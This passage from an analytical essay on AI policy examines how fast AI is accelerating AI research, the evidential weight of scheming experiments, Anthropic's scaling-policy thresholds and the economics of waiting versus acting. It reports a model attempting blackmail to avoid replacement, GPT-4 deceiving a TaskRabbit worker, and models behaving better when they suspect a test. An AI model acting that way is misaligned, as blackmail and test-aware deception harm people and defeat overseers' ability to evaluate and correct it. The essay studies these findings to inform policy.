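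Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' work. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and finds methods that make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of discoveries. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour.

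Cotra estimates that AI speeds up researchers' own work about tenfold, with a wide margin of error. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about twelvefold in informal polls. The similarity of the two figures gives only limited support to either, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own 2025 trial had shown that developers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

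The finding counts for more because some well-informed people had not expected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the finding is evidence about speed, and so about how long people would have to react to a danger, and is hardly evidence about what the systems will aim at. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low.

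### Chimpanzees, and models that suspect a test

In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. Herbert Terrace hoped to confirm such abilities with another chimpanzee, Nim, but found from video recordings that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in scheming research, which they say relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and describes results as if models had human motives. For instance, many people heard in 2023 that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots, often without hearing how much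 help and prompting the researchers had given it.

The criticism partly applies to the blackmail experiment. Its designers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office. But the experiment had a control condition, which rules out the explanation that these models blackmail whenever they find compromising emails. Sceptics should raise their estimate of the danger a little, probably by much less than if they took the 96 per cent at face value.

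A test can also make a model look safer than it is if the model suspects it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

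Those two rates show how much weaker a clean test result is as evidence of safety when the model suspects a test. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves at the higher rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and a safe model never misbehaves. If the runs are independent, the dangerous model has about one chance in nine million of getting through 20 runs without misbehaving, so a clean result would be overwhelming evidence of safety. If it suspects a test every time and misbehaves at the lower rate, its chance is about one in four, and the same result has a likelihood ratio of only about 4 in favour of safety. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, unless the model was simply playing a part it thought the testers wanted.

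### Evidence that companies control

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the main question. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

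Company summaries are a poor substitute for the evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version also gave a central estimate just below 2, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Readers needed that caveat to judge whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

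Most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose ways to change this in "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, 2025). They argue that policy should help produce evidence as well as respond to it. Under their proposals, governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to disclose more about their safety practices. Governments would also protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, since a company can otherwise close their accounts or threaten to sue. After release, governments would monitor harms, much as medical regulators collect reports of side effects.

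These proposals would help with some of the problems above. Outside researchers could repeat a contrived experiment with better controls, and incident reports would be more informative if companies also published how much people used each system. But disclosure would not stop a model from recognising a test. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to strengthen society's defences where the evidence supports it, and to bring scientists together to establish what they agree on.

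### Triggers on facts and triggers on expectations

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do in response to particular findings, as with the if-then commitments that Transformer recommends. Anthropic adopted such a rule in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive's reason was that commitments by one company made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead".

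Anthropic's current rules, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), include a threshold for automated research. A company can meet it by having models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and regular risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Stricter measures are only recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them unilaterally. One such measure is a strong argument that no insider, even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

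On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

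If the policy had required observed progress, Anthropic could still be arguing about whether an estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, meets a threshold of 2. Waiting for observed progress also delays safeguards. Suppose testers need three months to confirm a result and engineers need another six to install safeguards. During those nine months, time horizons would grow about 2.4 times if they double every seven months, and about sixfold if they double every three and a half. In the faster case, safeguards would be ready in time only if the trigger were set no higher than about one-sixth of the dangerous level.

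Basing a threshold on what a company expects brings the decision forward, but outsiders can't easily check those expectations. The same wording was already in force in August, when Anthropic reported a speedup below 2, and METR now thinks the company may plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. A company can lower its forecast a little to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold, or raise it a little to impress investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

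A low trigger based on observed facts avoids much of this. Whoever sets it makes the forecast once, in public, before knowing which model or company will reach it. Anyone with access to the test results can then check whether it has been reached. A low trigger also causes more false alarms, which are tolerable if the action is more testing or better security, but much harder to accept if it is a long halt.

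### What waiting is worth

Economists have a standard argument for delaying a decision. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, avoiding an irreversible step has an extra value that is left out of a simple comparison of averages. Suppose a government can dam a valley for a guaranteed benefit of 10. The wild valley has a 30 per cent chance of proving to be worth 30, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its average value is 9, so building the dam seems better. But if the government can wait a year, at a cost of 1, and learn the valley's value first, it will build only if the valley is worth nothing. Its average return is then (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 30) − 1 = 15.

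Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument. A bad law may be hard to repeal, and patients who die during a needless delay can't be brought back. But a company can't recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make it work), and extinction is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo. In AI policy, though, "waiting" usually means delaying restrictions while companies keep building, so a step that may be hard to undo goes ahead before its risks have been studied.

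A simple example shows when that kind of waiting is worthwhile. Acting now costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 100 that has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Never acting costs 5 on average, so acting now is better. The alternative is to wait, and pay the 1 only if the danger shows itself. Let s be the probability that a real danger would show itself in time. The average cost of waiting is

0.05 × [s × 1 + (1 − s) × 100] = 5 − 4.95s.

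This is less than 1 only if s is above 4/4.95, or about 0.81. More generally, if the danger has probability p, the loss is L, and action costs c and prevents a fraction e of the loss, waiting is better when

s > (peL − c) / [p(eL − c)].

Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if s is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Loss of 25 | 0.21 |
| Loss of 1,000 | 0.98 |
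| Action costs 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Action costs 3 | 0.41 |
| Action prevents half of the loss | 0.61 |
| Action prevents a fifth of the loss | 0 |

Acting now makes more sense when the possible loss is larger, or when the measure is cheaper or more effective. A measure that cost 3 and prevented only half of the loss would never be worth taking before the danger appeared. So the same person can consistently want reporting rules today and oppose a ban until there is more evidence. Someone who puts the probability of the danger at 1 per cent instead of 5 should always wait, because acting now costs as much as the loss it would prevent on average. At 20 per cent, waiting is better only if s is above 0.96.

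Two assumptions in the example favour waiting. The first is that late action works as well as early action. If action after a warning prevented less than 81 per cent of the loss, waiting would be worse even if a warning were certain. The second is that a harmless technology never triggers a warning. If it did so 20 per cent of the time, s would have to exceed 0.85 for waiting to be better.

For AI, s depends on four steps. The danger has to produce some sign, testers have to detect it, the company has to disclose it, and a government has to act before the harm occurs. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success given the ones before, s is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is too low. Each step would need a chance of about 95 per cent for s to be high enough. Models that recognise tests lower the chance of detection, and redactions lower the chance of disclosure. The chance that a government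 acts in time is low if abilities appear abruptly, as when OpenAI's models went from never breaking into AISI's hardest network to doing so in every completed run.

Nobody knows the true value of s, but people can raise it. In the original example, raising s from 0.6 to 0.85 cuts the average cost of waiting from 2.03 to 0.79. If better tests and reporting rules could do this for less than 0.21, paying for them and then waiting would be cheaper than acting now. Economists who want more evidence therefore have a reason to give early support to the measures Bommasani and colleagues propose.

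### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Governments have options between banning a technology and leaving it alone. In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that speeds up economic growth but might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it can, but people become more confident that it is safe as time passes without one. If a disaster occurs, some industries that adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one, so early adoption is partly irreversible.

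The best policy in their model is usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage. A single tax on every industry helps but is generally not enough, because industries differ in how much harm they could do. For example, a government might let AI write advertisements long before it let AI run a power grid.

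Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, thus has a case for caution that does not depend on predicting a catastrophe. But the planner in the model learns from a clean record, and one AI system's clean record is poor evidence about a later system with new abilities. Gradual adoption is therefore most useful for existing systems whose failures, such as errors in medical advice or bank loans, are visible and survivable.

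A limit on adoption by hospitals and banks would not affect how AI companies use their own models. A model may help build its successor before it reaches any customer, or without ever going on sale. For that reason, Brinsa considers the date when most of Anthropic's employees could first use a model one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.
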